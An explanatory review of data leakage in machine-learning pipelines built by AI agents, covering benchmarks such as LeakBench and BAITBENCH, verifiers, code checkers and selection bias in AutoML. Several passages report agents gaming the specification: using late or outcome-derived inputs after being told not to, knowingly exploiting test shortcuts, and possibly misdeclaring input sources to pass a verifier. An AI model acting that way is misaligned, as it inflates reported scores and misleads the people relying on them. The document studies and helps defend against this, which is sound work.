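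The first agent was a forward-selection program with no language model. In ten runs on the synthetic data, it picked all three late inputs every time, adding the first at step 2.8 on average. It also picked late inputs on both real datasets. The program doesn't interpret requests or form intentions, so choosing inputs by score alone is enough to produce the mistake.

With both versions of the request, all four small open models that ran on the researchers' own computers chose inputs that would not be known when the prediction is made. The larger models chose fewer of these inputs.

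For the hosted models, the researchers let each agent examine the synthetic data with Python and then commit to a list of inputs. In one version of the request, they told the agent to maximize AUC and gave no prediction time. In the other, they added that the model had to predict at admission and use no later information. The table shows how many runs used at least one late input.

| Model | Date (2026) | Maximize AUC | Predict at admission |
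|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, chat | September | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | August | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | August | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Ten runs per request give only a rough estimate of the leak rate. A result of 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, and 0 out of 10 with one as high as 31%. The difference between the two requests is still far too large to be luck. The DeepSeek V4.1-Flash row comes from a second batch, which the researchers made their main one after seeing the first. In the first batch, the agent had fewer steps, and nine of the 20 runs ended without a readable answer. The readable runs showed the same pattern, with leaks in all three runs for one request and none of the eight for the other.

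The Claude Fable 5.1 runs are the exception. The model worked in an empty folder with only the data and the task. It confirmed that the late inputs raised the AUC, but left them out because they would not exist at admission. Because there were only three runs per request and the setup differed from the others, it isn't possible to tell whether the model or the setup made the difference.

The August rows cover older models, and no transcripts of those runs survive, but they show that an explicit instruction has not always been enough. DeepSeek V3 failed to follow it nine times out of ten. Adding a warning that a program would check for leakage reduced its failures to five, and GPT-4o's from four to zero.

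The researchers did not send real patient records outside, so none of the hosted models were tested on them. The evidence from real data comes from the selection programs and a few runs with small local models. In the single run on the Chinese records, a model with 14 billion parameters reached an AUPRC of 0.28, which fell to 0.14 without the late inputs. The model left those inputs out when the request said to predict at admission. The synthetic table had only seven columns, so it is uncertain whether GPT-6 Astra would choose late inputs from a real hospital's table with hundreds of cryptic columns.

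### Why the AUC barely moves

To measure performance without leakage, the researchers removed the late inputs and retrained the same kind of model. On MIMIC-IV, the late inputs had raised the AUC by 0.07 and the AUPRC by 0.38. Someone who checked only the AUC would see a modest improvement, which a better algorithm might also produce.

The earlier example of 2,000 test rows shows where the difference comes from. With 80 of the 1,960 survivors ranked above all 40 deaths, the AUC was 0.96 and the AUPRC about 0.19. A leak is especially effective at removing false alarms like these. Suppose a late input moves 70 of the 80 survivors below the deaths. The AUC rises only to 0.995, because those 70 are less than 4% of all survivors. The AUPRC more than triples, to about 0.61, because it depends on the proportion of deaths among the highest-ranked rows, and the 40 deaths now have 10 false alarms above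 them instead of 80.

Leakage also inflates net benefit, a measure closer to how a model is used in practice. Net benefit counts the deaths that a model flags and subtracts its false alarms at a fixed exchange rate. If a ward acts on any predicted risk above 5%, the rate is 19 false alarms to one death. On MIMIC-IV, the apparent net benefit at that threshold was equivalent to catching 13.8 deaths per 1,000 patients with no false alarms, compared with 8.5 without the leaked inputs.

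Maximizing AUPRC instead of AUC does not keep late inputs out of the model. *LeakBench* repeated the forward selection using AUPRC, and the program again chose every late input in all ten runs, picking the first one at step 2.6 on average. AUPRC shows the gap between the apparent and the clean score more clearly than AUC does, but someone has to suspect a column and retrain the model without it to see that gap, because an AUPRC of 0.47 alone does not reveal the leak.

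### Whose mistake it is

In the set of runs where all 10 leaked, GPT-6 Astra was not told when the model would make its predictions, but the benchmark judged the model as if it predicted at admission. The request literally asked for the highest AUC, and the agent delivered it. *LeakBench* therefore calls these runs a misspecified objective. It reserves the more serious charge of gaming the specification for agents that use inputs that would not be known at prediction time after being told not to.

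This defense has some merit. A model that predicts on day five can use a complication from day two, but one that predicts at admission can't. An agent can't tell from a table which model the ward wants, and the user didn't say, though one sentence would have been enough.

But the defense doesn't cover length of stay. A hospital death ends the stay, so the final length of stay isn't known until the outcome is, and no prediction time would make the column usable. An agent can see this from what the column means, without knowing the ward's routine. The September runs suggest that the models did know what it means, since GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash dropped every late input once the request mentioned admission. They had the same knowledge in the other runs but did not apply it.

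The instruction in those runs gave the prediction time and also forbade later information. The ward manager might think to give the time ("we need this 24 hours after they arrive") but not to forbid later information. No run tested a request that gave only the time, so an ordinary user may get worse results than the zeros suggest.

It is reasonable to expect the user to say when the prediction will be made, and the agent to ask if the user doesn't. Agents do not reliably ask for missing details. *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in finance. A language model played an investor with a particular trading strategy in mind, who started with a vague idea and revealed each detail only when the agent brought it up. Four coding agents, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, brought up 54% to 64% of the details they had not been given. The finished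 strategies got 66% to 83% of the details that never came up wrong. Sessions in which the agent asked about more of the details tended to score higher.

### Whether saying it is enough

The simulated investor in *FINCosmos* volunteered one detail, the last date from which the agent could use data. The agent then had to find prices and company figures on the web and run a backtest, a calculation of what a strategy would have earned in the past. In 55 of 120 sessions, none of the delivered data came from after that date. In 63, every simulated trade came after the signal that triggered it and used only figures that were already public.

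The remaining sessions are not all leaks, because an agent also failed if it handed over nothing that could be checked, and 70% of the agents' turns ran into a five-minute limit. The 35 sessions that ended with a satisfied investor give a clearer measure. In 15 of them, the agent had used data from after the cutoff or made trades before the signal they were based on. Codex kept its data within the cutoff date in 24 of 30 sessions, and none of the other three agents did so in more than 11.

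This is much worse than zero leaks in ten runs, but the task was harder. In the synthetic hospital task, the agent had to leave out three of seven columns to follow the instruction. Here it had to work out the date of every row it fetched, and the web mixes original figures with later revisions.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found even less effect from a rule in the request. Its tables contain other kinds of shortcuts, such as near-copies of test rows in the training data, which raise the visible test score but fail on hidden rows. Across seven agents, 60.2% of runs exploited a shortcut or showed the gap between visible and hidden scores that a shortcut produces. When the request warned against leakage and duplicates, 54.0% still did. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the improvement, falling from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro got slightly worse. Most agents noticed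 the shortcut in the great majority of runs in which they used it.

These models are older than the ones in the September hospital runs, which may explain part of the difference, but the wording may explain more. An agent told to "predict at admission" can check whether each column would be known by then, whereas an agent given only a general warning about leakage has to decide for itself what counts, while the rest of its instructions are to keep improving the score.

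### Checking where an input came from

Because instructions are unreliable, *LeakBench* also introduces a checking program called a verifier. The agent submits a record of its decisions, including the inputs and the source columns of any input it computed. The verifier looks up the availability of each source, applies the rule, and retrains the model without the late inputs to estimate the clean score. It also checks for other problems, such as the same patient appearing in both training and test data.

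On 90 test submissions with known answers, the verifier made no errors in identifying inputs that would not be known at prediction time. Its makers wrote those submissions, so this mostly confirms that the code applies the rule as intended.

In another test, the researchers changed only the column names, either to meaningless codes (f_01 to f_07) or to misleading names, so that length of stay became "severity_index". The forward-selection program never reads names and, as expected, chose the same three late inputs in all ten runs. A filter with a list of forbidden names caught the leak in 10 of 10 runs with the original names, but in 0 of 10 with either set of new names. The verifier caught the leak in every run because it checks where each column came from.

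They also tried this on the local language model with 14 billion parameters. With the original column names, the model chose a late input in three of five runs. With new names, it did so in all five runs that produced a usable answer, and another five runs produced none. Clear column names may therefore help a language model notice a late input, though these samples are tiny.

The researchers compared five defenses on the same leaky set of inputs. "Folding in" means hiding a late column inside a computed input.

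| Defense | Delivers a model | Needs a list of forbidden columns | Survives renaming | Survives folding in | Clean AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on names | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0.277 |
| Remove forbidden columns before the search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.292 |
| Reject any leaky model | No | No | Yes | Yes | – |
| Verifier drops late inputs, then retrains | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 0.277 |
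| Verifier reports back, agent revises | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 0.269 |

*LeakBench* favors the fourth defense, the verifier, because it delivers a model and needs no list of forbidden columns. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because the verifier needs an availability label for every source column, which someone who knows how the hospital fills in its records has to supply. Anyone who has those labels can quickly make the list. Removing the listed columns before the search also gave the best clean score, probably because the search could then choose its inputs from what was really available, instead of losing some of them afterwards. The verifier does have an advantage with inputs that an agent creates during the search, since no list could have named them.

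The last defense is a repair loop, in which the agent revises its choices using the verifier's feedback until the verifier finds no more problems or the allowed rounds run out. The researchers varied how much detail the feedback gave, using the same local model and three runs per version. Asking the agent to try again fixed nothing in three rounds, and neither did telling it only that the model had failed. The agent removed every late input in one round when the feedback either named the columns or stated the principle that inputs must exist at the prediction time. Clean AUPRC was lower when the feedback stated only the principle (0.226, against 0.261 when it named the columns), because in two of the three runs the agent also removed legitimate inputs.

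Even so, the researchers acknowledge that the loop added nothing beyond what dropping the flagged columns had already achieved. They see a use for it with mistakes that no fixed rule can describe, but they haven't tested that.

### Leaks inside the agent's own code

The verifier relies on the agent to declare the sources of each input. An input with no declared sources fails. This check caught an early Claude run that had computed some counts using a column that would not be known at prediction time. But if the agent declares that an input comes from age and sex when it comes from length of stay, the input passes. When the agent writes code, the researchers can partly fix this by reading the sources from the code that ran instead of from the declaration.

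An honest declaration can also miss the problem, because a column's values may be known in time for some rows but not for others. *Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen* (2026) describes an agent running Grok 4.5 that wrote new inputs for a prediction task about events. Two of the inputs, both with "hist" in their names, averaged past outcomes by week. When the prediction fell in the middle of a week, the average included outcomes from later that week. The researchers found the two inputs by reading the agent's work and prompting it to check itself, and excluded them from the reported results.

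A second agent is not a reliable reviewer of such code. *AQuA* (2026), which describes agents that research trading strategies, reports a failure in an earlier version where one agent wrote the inputs and another checked them for future information. The reviewer passed an input that was divided by a total for the whole trading day, so its value at ten in the morning depended on trades that afternoon. The input scored far above comparable ones, but the advantage disappeared on a new split of the data, and a person then traced the problem to the total. *AQuA* attributes the reviewer's mistake to the tendency of author and reviewer to make the same errors. In *LeakBench*, a local language model judged 22 submissions and agreed with the verifier on leakage 86% of the time, which is also too low for a final check.

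*AQuA* no longer lets the agent write code for inputs. The agent instead combines ready-made operations, and those that work over time can read only values up to the current moment. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), which predicts students' results from their activity in online courses, does something similar by removing everything after the prediction time from every source table before computing anything. An average computed over the whole course before this step would already include later weeks. On the ward, the agent could similarly be given each patient's record as it stood at hour 24. The manager's table can't be cut this way because it has one row per finished stay and no times, so somebody would have to get the data from the hospital's record system.

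Fonseca (2026) points out in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* that an agent may know about events after the prediction date from the text its language model was trained on. For example, an agent that builds a model of last year's share prices may already know which companies did well, and inspecting its code and data columns would not rule this out.

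## Mistakes in preparing and splitting the data

Even if every column in the ward manager's table is available at hour 24, the score can be wrong. An agent also has to fill in missing values, rescale columns and choose which rows to test on, and each of these steps can carry information from the test rows into the model. Software that analyzes the code can often detect statistics computed before the split, or rows copied into both the training and test sets. It can't detect that a split has put one admission of a patient in the training set and another in the test set, because that depends on which patient each row describes.

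### Statistics computed before the split

Laboratory values have gaps, and a common way to fill them is with the column's median. The mistake lies in the order of the steps:

```
fill the gaps in sodium with the median of all 10,000 rows
split the rows into training and test data
```

The median now depends partly on the test rows. The correct order takes one more line:

```
split the rows into training and test data
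compute the median of sodium from the training rows
fill the gaps in both parts with that median
```

Rescaling a column has the same problem. Suppose a script rescales four patients' ages so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, and the last patient is in the test data.

| Part | Age | Scaled with all rows | Scaled with the training rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20 | 0 | 0 |
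| Training | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Training | 60 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Test | 100 | 1 | 2 |

If the test patient's value were 50 instead of 100, the training patients' values in the third column would change to 0, 0.5 and 1, even though the training patients are the same. Their values in the last column would not change.

This seldom matters much. Leaving 2,000 random rows out of 10,000 hardly moves a median, and Roth found almost no effect from such steps. It matters a great deal when the step also uses the outcome column. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this in *Data Leakage in Notebooks* with a script that generates 200 rows, each with 10,000 columns of random numbers and an outcome as random as a coin flip. The script picks the 25 columns that best match the outcome across all 200 rows, then splits the rows and trains a model. The model should be right about half the time,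 but its test accuracy is 0.76 because, as in the brain-scan study, choosing inputs with all the data picked up chance matches.

### Copied rows on both sides

An agent may multiply the ward's 200 deaths before it splits the table:

```
copy each of the 200 deaths until there are 9,800
split the rows at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing
```

Each death now appears 49 times, with about 39 copies in the training data and 10 in the test data. A model that memorizes rows will identify practically every death in the test data. Deaths also make up half of the test data instead of 2%, so even random predictions get an AUPRC of about 0.5. To avoid both problems, the agent should split the data first and copy only the deaths in the training data.

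SMOTE, a popular method, creates new rare cases instead of copying existing ones. It takes a patient who died, finds a similar patient who also died, and adds a new row between the two. It might combine patients aged 70 and 80 into one aged 74, with the other values mixed in the same proportion. A search for identical rows wouldn't find these artificial rows, but one in the training data can still be very close to the test patient it came from.

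The table may also contain duplicates before the agent starts, for instance because somebody combined two exports that overlap by a month.

### One patient on both sides

| Patient | Admitted | Random split |
|---|---|---|
| A | March | Training |
| B | April | Training |
| A | July | Test |
| A | November | Training |

Patient A's three rows aren't copies, since the laboratory values differ, but A's sex, chronic illnesses and many of A's usual values stay the same. If the model is predicting something equally stable, such as whether the patient has diabetes, it can get the July row right just by recognizing A.

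The effect is harder to predict for death in the hospital. A patient who came back must have survived the earlier stays, so a model that recognizes patient A as a survivor is right about every stay except possibly the last.

The remedy is to split the list of patients instead of the list of admissions:

```
put 80% of the patients in the training part and 20% in the test part
put every admission in the same part as its patient
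```

Keeping test rows away from the agent doesn't solve this by itself. If the manager held back 2,000 random admissions, A could still be on both sides of the split. Yang and colleagues recommend external test data when one team builds a model for another, but point out that whoever holds back the data must understand it well enough to split it properly.

### A random split of data with dates

| Month of admission | Random split | Split by date |
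|---|---|---|
| January | Training | Training |
| February | Test | Training |
| March | Training | Training |
| April | Test | Test |
| May | Training | Test |

With the random split, the model is tested on April patients after learning from both March and May data. If the laboratory switched to a new measuring device in April, the May rows would include values from the new device, which would help the model with the April patients. In real use, the model would have no data from after the switch. The split by date includes this difficulty in the test.

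Data measured at regular intervals can also leak, because builders often cut one long series into overlapping windows. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026), which introduces a program that looks for errors in scientific code, reports finding this in the published code of a forecasting study. If each window covers seven days and the next one starts a day later, the two share six days. A random split then puts a near-copy of almost every test window in the training data. Even a split by date leaves some shared days at the boundary, unless the builder removes the windows that cross it.

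Splitting by date and splitting by patient can conflict. Suppose patient A has hospital stays in March, July and November. If the data is split at a date in August, the first two stays are in the training data and the third is in the test data. That is realistic if the model will be used on the same ward, where some of next year's patients will have stayed before. If the model will be used at another hospital, all of A's stays should be in the same part of the split. The right split therefore depends on where the model will be used, which can't be determined from the table.

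### What people do in public notebooks

Yang and colleagues also provide a human baseline for some of these mistakes. They wrote a program that analyzes notebooks, the documents in which data scientists write and run code piece by piece. The analysis is static, meaning that it reads the code without running it and never sees the data. Their main example, in plain words, has several mistakes:

```
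1  keep the half of the columns that best match the outcome, using all rows
2  split the rows into training and test data
3  train model A on the training rows and score it on the test rows
4  train model B on all rows and score it on the test rows
5  keep the model with the higher score
```

The program finds the variables that hold tables, follows each table through the code, and labels every operation by how it affects the rows. Filling missing values with a fixed number treats each row separately, so it can't leak information. Computing an average or choosing columns combines many rows and can carry information between them. Oversampling creates new rows from existing ones, so a later split no longer separates the new rows from the originals properly. The researchers labeled the functions of popular libraries by hand from their documentation.

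The program then finds the commands that train and score models, traces their data back to the source, and reports three types of leakage:

- Preprocessing leakage means that the training data depend on a calculation that included test rows, as in line 1.
- Overlap leakage means that a model trains on the rows that test it, or on rows derived from them, as in line 4.
- Multi-test leakage means that every score comes from data used more than once for scoring, so no fresh rows remain for a final test of the model chosen in line 5.

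The rule for multi-test leakage relies on a guess, because the commands for scoring a model on validation data and on test data are identical. The program treats any data used repeatedly for scoring as validation data. It gives a false warning if the author keeps the real test data outside the notebook.

To check the program, one researcher labeled 100 random notebooks by hand and consulted a second about every disagreement with the program. The first researcher had mislabeled seven notebooks, so even an expert looking for leakage can misjudge it. The program could process 94 of the notebooks, and it found 40 of the 59 leaks in them (67.8% recall). It gave 41 warnings, of which 40 were correct (97.6% precision). The paper's headline figure is 92.9% accuracy, but a program that never gave a warning would have been 79% accurate.

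The researchers then ran the program on every suitable notebook in GitHub repositories created in September 2021, and on notebooks from two Kaggle competitions.

| Notebooks | Number | Preprocessing | Overlap | Multi-test | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from GitHub | 107,603 | 12.3% | 6.5% | 18.5% | 29.6% |
| Popular ones | 920 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 15.9% | 20.9% |
| Tutorials | 1,157 | 3.9% | 2.9% | 11.3% | 16.2% |
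| Course assignments | 7,576 | 13.9% | 7.4% | 22.0% | 33.0% |
| Kaggle, most votes | 312 | 56.1% | – | – | – |
| Kaggle, most recent | 358 | 55.8% | – | – | – |

The 29.6% figure probably underestimates how often people make these mistakes. The program misses about a third of the leaks, and about a third of the GitHub notebooks don't train a model. Of the 100 notebooks labeled by hand, 40 had at least one leak.

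On average, 293 lines of code separate the calculation that leaks from the line that uses the training data, which helps explain why people overlook the problem. Many libraries offer a partial remedy called a pipeline, which bundles the preparation with the model and computes every average from the training rows alone. Only 5.5% of the notebooks used one, and 18.1% of those still had preprocessing leakage, often because the author left part of the preparation outside it.

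These figures measure faulty code and don't show whether the resulting scores were wrong. When the researchers corrected some of the notebooks, the accuracy often barely changed. They couldn't test this systematically because public notebooks are hard to rerun.

### Joining the training and test tables

The high rate on Kaggle has a simple cause. Kaggle usually gives competitors the test rows without the outcomes, and many competitors join the two tables so that they have to clean the data only once:

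```
all = training table + test table
fill the gaps in all with its medians
separate all into the training table and the test table again
```

In a competition this is defensible, because everyone has the test rows and the aim is to predict those rows. But the ward manager wants predictions for patients who haven't arrived yet, so no one can include their data in a median. The 56% shouldn't be applied to Kaggle as a whole, because Yang and colleagues chose two competitions popular with beginners, on *Titanic* survival and house prices, for the amount of preparation they need.

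Language models learn from public code, including a great deal from Kaggle. In *SEMPIPES*, a paper on data pipelines with steps written by language models, Ovcharenko, Boehm and Schelter (2026) suspect that agents picked up the habit of joining the two tables from Kaggle code. They had often seen agents do this in their own experiments, and they looked for published pipelines to confirm it. They found such pipelines only in the code repository of CatDB, a system that generates pipelines with a language model. The repository also contains pipelines by AIDE, the agent that searches through possible scripts.

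An appendix lists three pipelines from each system as examples of this leakage. These six examples show that agents make this mistake, but not how often, and Ovcharenko and colleagues call their inspection superficial. They also asked for the records of agents' work from two benchmark studies. The MLE-bench team refused, and the other team hadn't replied by late January 2026.

MLE-bench gives agents little reason to drop the habit, since a pooled median does as little harm there as it does for human competitors.

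Samsonau provides a small piece of evidence that a newer model can introduce unintended methodological errors. To test the checking program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was used to write 50 short scientific scripts with 148 deliberate bugs. The check found 27 more real bugs that the model hadn't been asked to include. This count isn't a leakage rate, because the 27 can be bugs of any type and the model had been asked to write faulty code.

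### MLE-STAR's leakage checker

Nam and colleagues saw their agent join the two tables as well, so they gave MLE-STAR a checker that examines each script before it runs:

1. A language model reads the script and copies out the block of code that prepares the validation and test rows.
2. In the same answer, it states whether those rows can influence the training.
3. If they can, a second request asks the model to rewrite the block without the leak.
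4. The corrected block replaces the original, and the script runs.

Most of the experiments used Gemini 2.0 Flash both to write the scripts and to check them. The checker may therefore overlook the same things as the writer, as *AQuA*'s reviewer did.

In one of the two published examples, a script joined the training and test tables and filled gaps in columns such as age with the median of the combined data. The checker's version computes the statistics from the training rows and applies them to the test rows.

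In the other example, the agent worked without the checker on Spaceship Titanic, a Kaggle competition to predict which passengers of a fictional spaceship ended up in another dimension. While trying to improve its script, the agent built new inputs from the outcome column. Target encoding, which Roth also tested, produces inputs of this kind.

| Accuracy | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
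| Validation data | 0.8188 | 0.8677 |
| Test data | 0.8033 | 0.7343 |

The outcome column doesn't exist for the test rows, so the model had learned to rely on information that was no longer there. The difference between the two scores grew from under 2 percentage points to more than 13. An agent that goes by the validation score would keep this change and give the ward manager only the validation accuracy of 87%, although the model is right 73% of the time.

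These examples differ greatly in importance. The pooled median is usually harmless, but inputs built from the outcome made this model worse than the one it replaced. The checker answers "yes" to both, so counting its corrections wouldn't show how many mattered. The drop in test accuracy comes from a single competition, which isn't enough to tell how often agents make this mistake or how often the checker catches it.

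### Programs that check code

Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković's *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning* describes a method meant to prove that a notebook has no leakage. Abstract interpretation means reasoning about every possible run of a program at once, using a simplified description of the data instead of the data itself. Here the description records which source rows each table contains and whether an earlier step combined information from several rows. A notebook passes if its training and test data come from different rows and neither was affected by a step that combined information across rows.

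This program found 25 real leaks in 2,111 Kaggle notebooks, with a precision of 93%. That is about one leak per 84 notebooks, whereas Yang and colleagues reported leakage in more than half of their Kaggle notebooks. Their choice of competitions explains some of the gap, but the gap is so large that the two programs probably use different definitions of leakage.

Both are research programs that ordinary users would struggle to run. In *LeakageDetector 2.0*, Truong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the analysis by Yang and colleagues into an extension for VS Code, a popular code editor, and added buttons that repair the leaks. They relied on the earlier accuracy figures rather than measuring the extension's own, and three students tried it out.

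The repairs need careful checking, which a ward manager who can't read the code can't do. For multi-test leakage, the extension inserts a command that loads new test data, which the user may not have. For preprocessing leakage, the repaired code printed in the paper tries to split a table before creating it and mixes up two of the four resulting parts, so it wouldn't run. AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues (2025), in *LeakageDetector*, describe an earlier version that handles multi-test leakage by renaming the reused test data and leaving a note to load fresh data under the new name. They call such repairs a skeleton and say that the repairs can't replace human judgment.

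Alturayeif and Hassine (2025), in *Data leakage detection in machine learning code*, trained a classifier to detect leakage instead of writing rules. They labeled 1,904 short pieces of Kaggle code, of which 115 had leakage, and used them to train CodeBERT, a language model for code. It reached 83% precision and 64% recall. Active learning, in which the model selects which pieces people label next, raised these to 86% and 70% with fewer than half the labels. The test set contained only about two dozen leaks, so all these figures are rough.

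They also asked an older GPT model to judge the same code without training it for the task. When the request contained no examples, 6% of its warnings were right, which is no better than flagging pieces at random, since 6% of them had leakage. With three examples in the request, 19% of its warnings were right, and it caught 52% of the pieces with leakage. Current models are far more capable, so these results are weak evidence of how well a checker like MLE-STAR's would work with one of them. But every method in this study judged isolated pieces of code, and a piece that rescales a column may not show whether the data was split before that step.

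Samsonau's program, scicode-lint, uses two models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote questions about 66 types of bug, such as whether the code computes averages from data that include test rows. A small model that can run on the user's computer then answers these questions about one file at a time. Samsonau tested scicode-lint on the notebooks that Yang and colleagues had labeled by hand, so readers can compare these two programs more directly than the others.

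| Checker | Reads | Tested on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-flow analysis | A notebook | 94 GitHub notebooks | 97.6% | 67.8% |
| Abstract interpretation | A notebook | 2,111 Kaggle notebooks | 93% | – |
| CodeBERT with active learning | A piece of code | 381 pieces from Kaggle | 86% | 70% |
| Older GPT with three examples | A piece of code | The same 381 pieces | 19% | 52% |
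| scicode-lint, preprocessing leakage | A file | The labeled GitHub notebooks | 65% | 100% |
| scicode-lint, multi-test leakage | A file | The labeled GitHub notebooks | 80% | 18% |
| scicode-lint, overlap leakage | A file | The labeled GitHub notebooks | – | 0% |

For preprocessing leakage, scicode-lint found every case, but about a third of its warnings were wrong. The data-flow analysis found roughly three quarters of the cases, with at most one false warning. A specialist could use both and discard the false warnings by hand. The data-flow analysis is more useful for a non-expert because its warnings are nearly always right, though code that gets no warning may still be flawed.

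scicode-lint did worse on code from published studies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed its 21 most serious warnings, a group that includes leakage, and confirmed only five.

### Why code doesn't show whose rows they are

None of these programs can detect when two rows describe the same patient. The command for a random split is the same whether the table has one admission per patient or four, and the programs don't open the table. Yang and colleagues leave out dependent rows and time series because recognizing them requires understanding what the data mean. Urban and colleagues also leave out cases where one group appears in both training and test data, but suggest that an additional analysis of the data could find them.

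Column names can help a language model. The name "admission_date" suggests that row order matters, and scicode-lint includes a question about time order. The name "patient_id" is a similar clue, if the code mentions it.

Checking the data directly can catch some of these mistakes. Yang and colleagues mention Deepchecks, a library that looks for identical rows in the training and test data. It would catch an admission exported twice, but not A's March and July stays, which have different values. The verifier in *LeakBench* checks whether a patient appears in both sets, but this only works if the table shows which rows belong to which patient. Hospitals often remove patient numbers before sharing data, to protect privacy. If the ward manager's table came without them, only someone with access to the original records could split it by patient.

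## Picking the best of many models, and what AutoML studies show

Even with proper inputs and a sound split, a model's reported score can be too high if the model was picked as the best of many, because the top score may be partly luck. A short calculation shows roughly how large this selection bias is. The same problem has affected AutoML tools for more than a decade, so studies of them also show which mistakes fixed, well-tested code can prevent.

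### How much of the best score is luck

Imagine 100 models that are all right about exactly 80% of future patients. A builder scores each of them on 500 validation cases. The scores scatter around 80%, and their standard error, the typical distance between a score and the truth, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

The scores roughly follow a normal distribution. If *K* equally good models have independent scores, the best score therefore exceeds the truth by about

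standard error × *E*<sub>K</sub>,

where *E*<sub>K</sub> is the expected maximum of *K* random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 100 draws it is 2.51, so the winner scores about 84.5% on average, 4.5 points too high. With 5,000 validation cases the standard error falls to 0.57 points and the excess to 1.4.

| Models compared | Excess with 500 cases | With 2,000 cases | With 5,000 cases |
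|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 points | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The number of models matters less than the number of cases. With 500 cases, going from 100 models to 1,000 adds only 1.3 points to the excess, whereas quadrupling the number of cases always halves it.

The scores of real candidates are correlated because the models are tested on the same validation rows, and most of them get the same easy patients right and the same unusual ones wrong. Part of the luck in each score is therefore shared by all the models. This part raises or lowers every score together, so it doesn't affect which model is picked. If every pair of scores has correlation *ρ*, the excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − *ρ*). At a correlation of 0.9, the 4.5 points become 1.4. A search that makes small changes to one model therefore inflates the score less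 than a search among very different models.

The ward manager's validation data include only 40 deaths, so an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.042, by a common approximation. The highest-scoring of 30 equally good scripts would have an AUC 0.086 too high if their scores were independent, and 0.027 too high if the scores had a correlation of 0.9.

### A wrong score and a wrong choice

In that example, picking the winner does no harm to the model itself, since all the candidates are equally good. In a real search they differ, and luck can also make a worse model win. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, define the two harms separately. Hyperparameters are the settings that someone chooses before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. Take a search that improves its best validation score twice:

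| Settings tried | Validation accuracy of the current best | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the default) | 78% | 78% |
| 20 | 81% | 80% |
| 90 | 83% | 79% |

The final score is 4 points too high, which Schneider and colleagues call meta-overfitting. The final model is also 1 point worse than the one the search had after 20 settings, which they call overtuning. In their notation, λ*<sub>t</sub> is the setting with the lowest validation error among the first *t*:

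- meta-overfitting = test error of λ*<sub>t</sub> − validation error of λ*<sub>t</sub>
- overtuning = test error of λ*<sub>t</sub> − lowest test error of any earlier or current best setting

Relative overtuning is the loss divided by the largest real improvement over the default achieved by any model the search selected along the way. Here, a loss of 1 point divided by an improvement of 2 points gives 0.5. If the value is above 1, the user would have been better off with the default.

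Overtuning can't occur without some meta-overfitting, but meta-overfitting can occur without overtuning. If every model's validation score is 4 points too high, the search still chooses the right model. Schneider and colleagues consider the choice the real concern, because a search uses validation scores only to rank settings. That makes sense for a specialist who will test the chosen model again. But the ward manager may use the score to decide whether to rely on the model at all, so an inflated score is harmful to the manager even when the search chooses the right model.

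### From Cawley and Talbot to AutoML

Ng (1997) warned that the model with the lowest validation error may not be the best one. Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed on synthetic data that validation performance can keep improving while test performance gets worse. According to Schneider and colleagues, Cawley and Talbot's evidence from real data was more limited.

AutoML made this an everyday risk, since a tool can try hundreds of settings without anyone watching. Schneider and colleagues summarize two studies that measured the effect. Fabris and Freitas (2019) ran auto-sklearn, a widely used tool, on 17 datasets and compared its internal validation AUC with the AUC on outside test data. Gaps were common in datasets with 1,000 rows or fewer, but they did not grow significantly with the number of settings tried. Schröder and colleagues (2025) used 64 datasets and found that the gap did grow with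 longer searches when the search used earlier scores to choose what to try next. The results may differ because the gap is expected to grow so slowly that 17 datasets might be too few to detect it.

Schneider and colleagues reanalyzed the search records of seven large studies to find out how often a search ends with a worse model than one it had selected earlier. They left out the 38.5% of searches in which tuning never improved the test score by more than 0.001, because relative overtuning is unstable there. About 60% of the remaining searches ended with the best model they had selected at any point, and about 10% ended with a model worse than the default. These shares varied widely between studies, from almost no overtuning in one to overtuning in more than half of the searches in two others. The 10% includes searches where the loss was tiny, because a tiny loss counts as severe when the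 possible gain was also tiny.

In one of the seven studies, Schneider and colleagues varied the conditions systematically to estimate the effect of each. They ran 14,400 searches, each trying 500 random settings, on ten prediction problems with 500, 1,000 or 5,000 rows, plus 5,000 separate test rows. The first line of the table shows the starting point, a linear model chosen by accuracy on a single validation set taken from 500 rows of data. The other lines show the average effect of changing one condition.

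| Condition | Excess of the validation score | Loss compared with the best setting tried |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| AUC instead of accuracy | +0.021 | +0.012 |
| CatBoost, a method that combines decision trees | +0.021 | +0.007 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | −0.020 | −0.006 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | −0.028 | −0.007 |
| 5,000 rows | −0.026 | −0.010 |

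These are averages across all the other conditions, so adding several together gives only a rough guide. They still suggest that a user with a small table should ask for repeated cross-validation instead of a single validation set.

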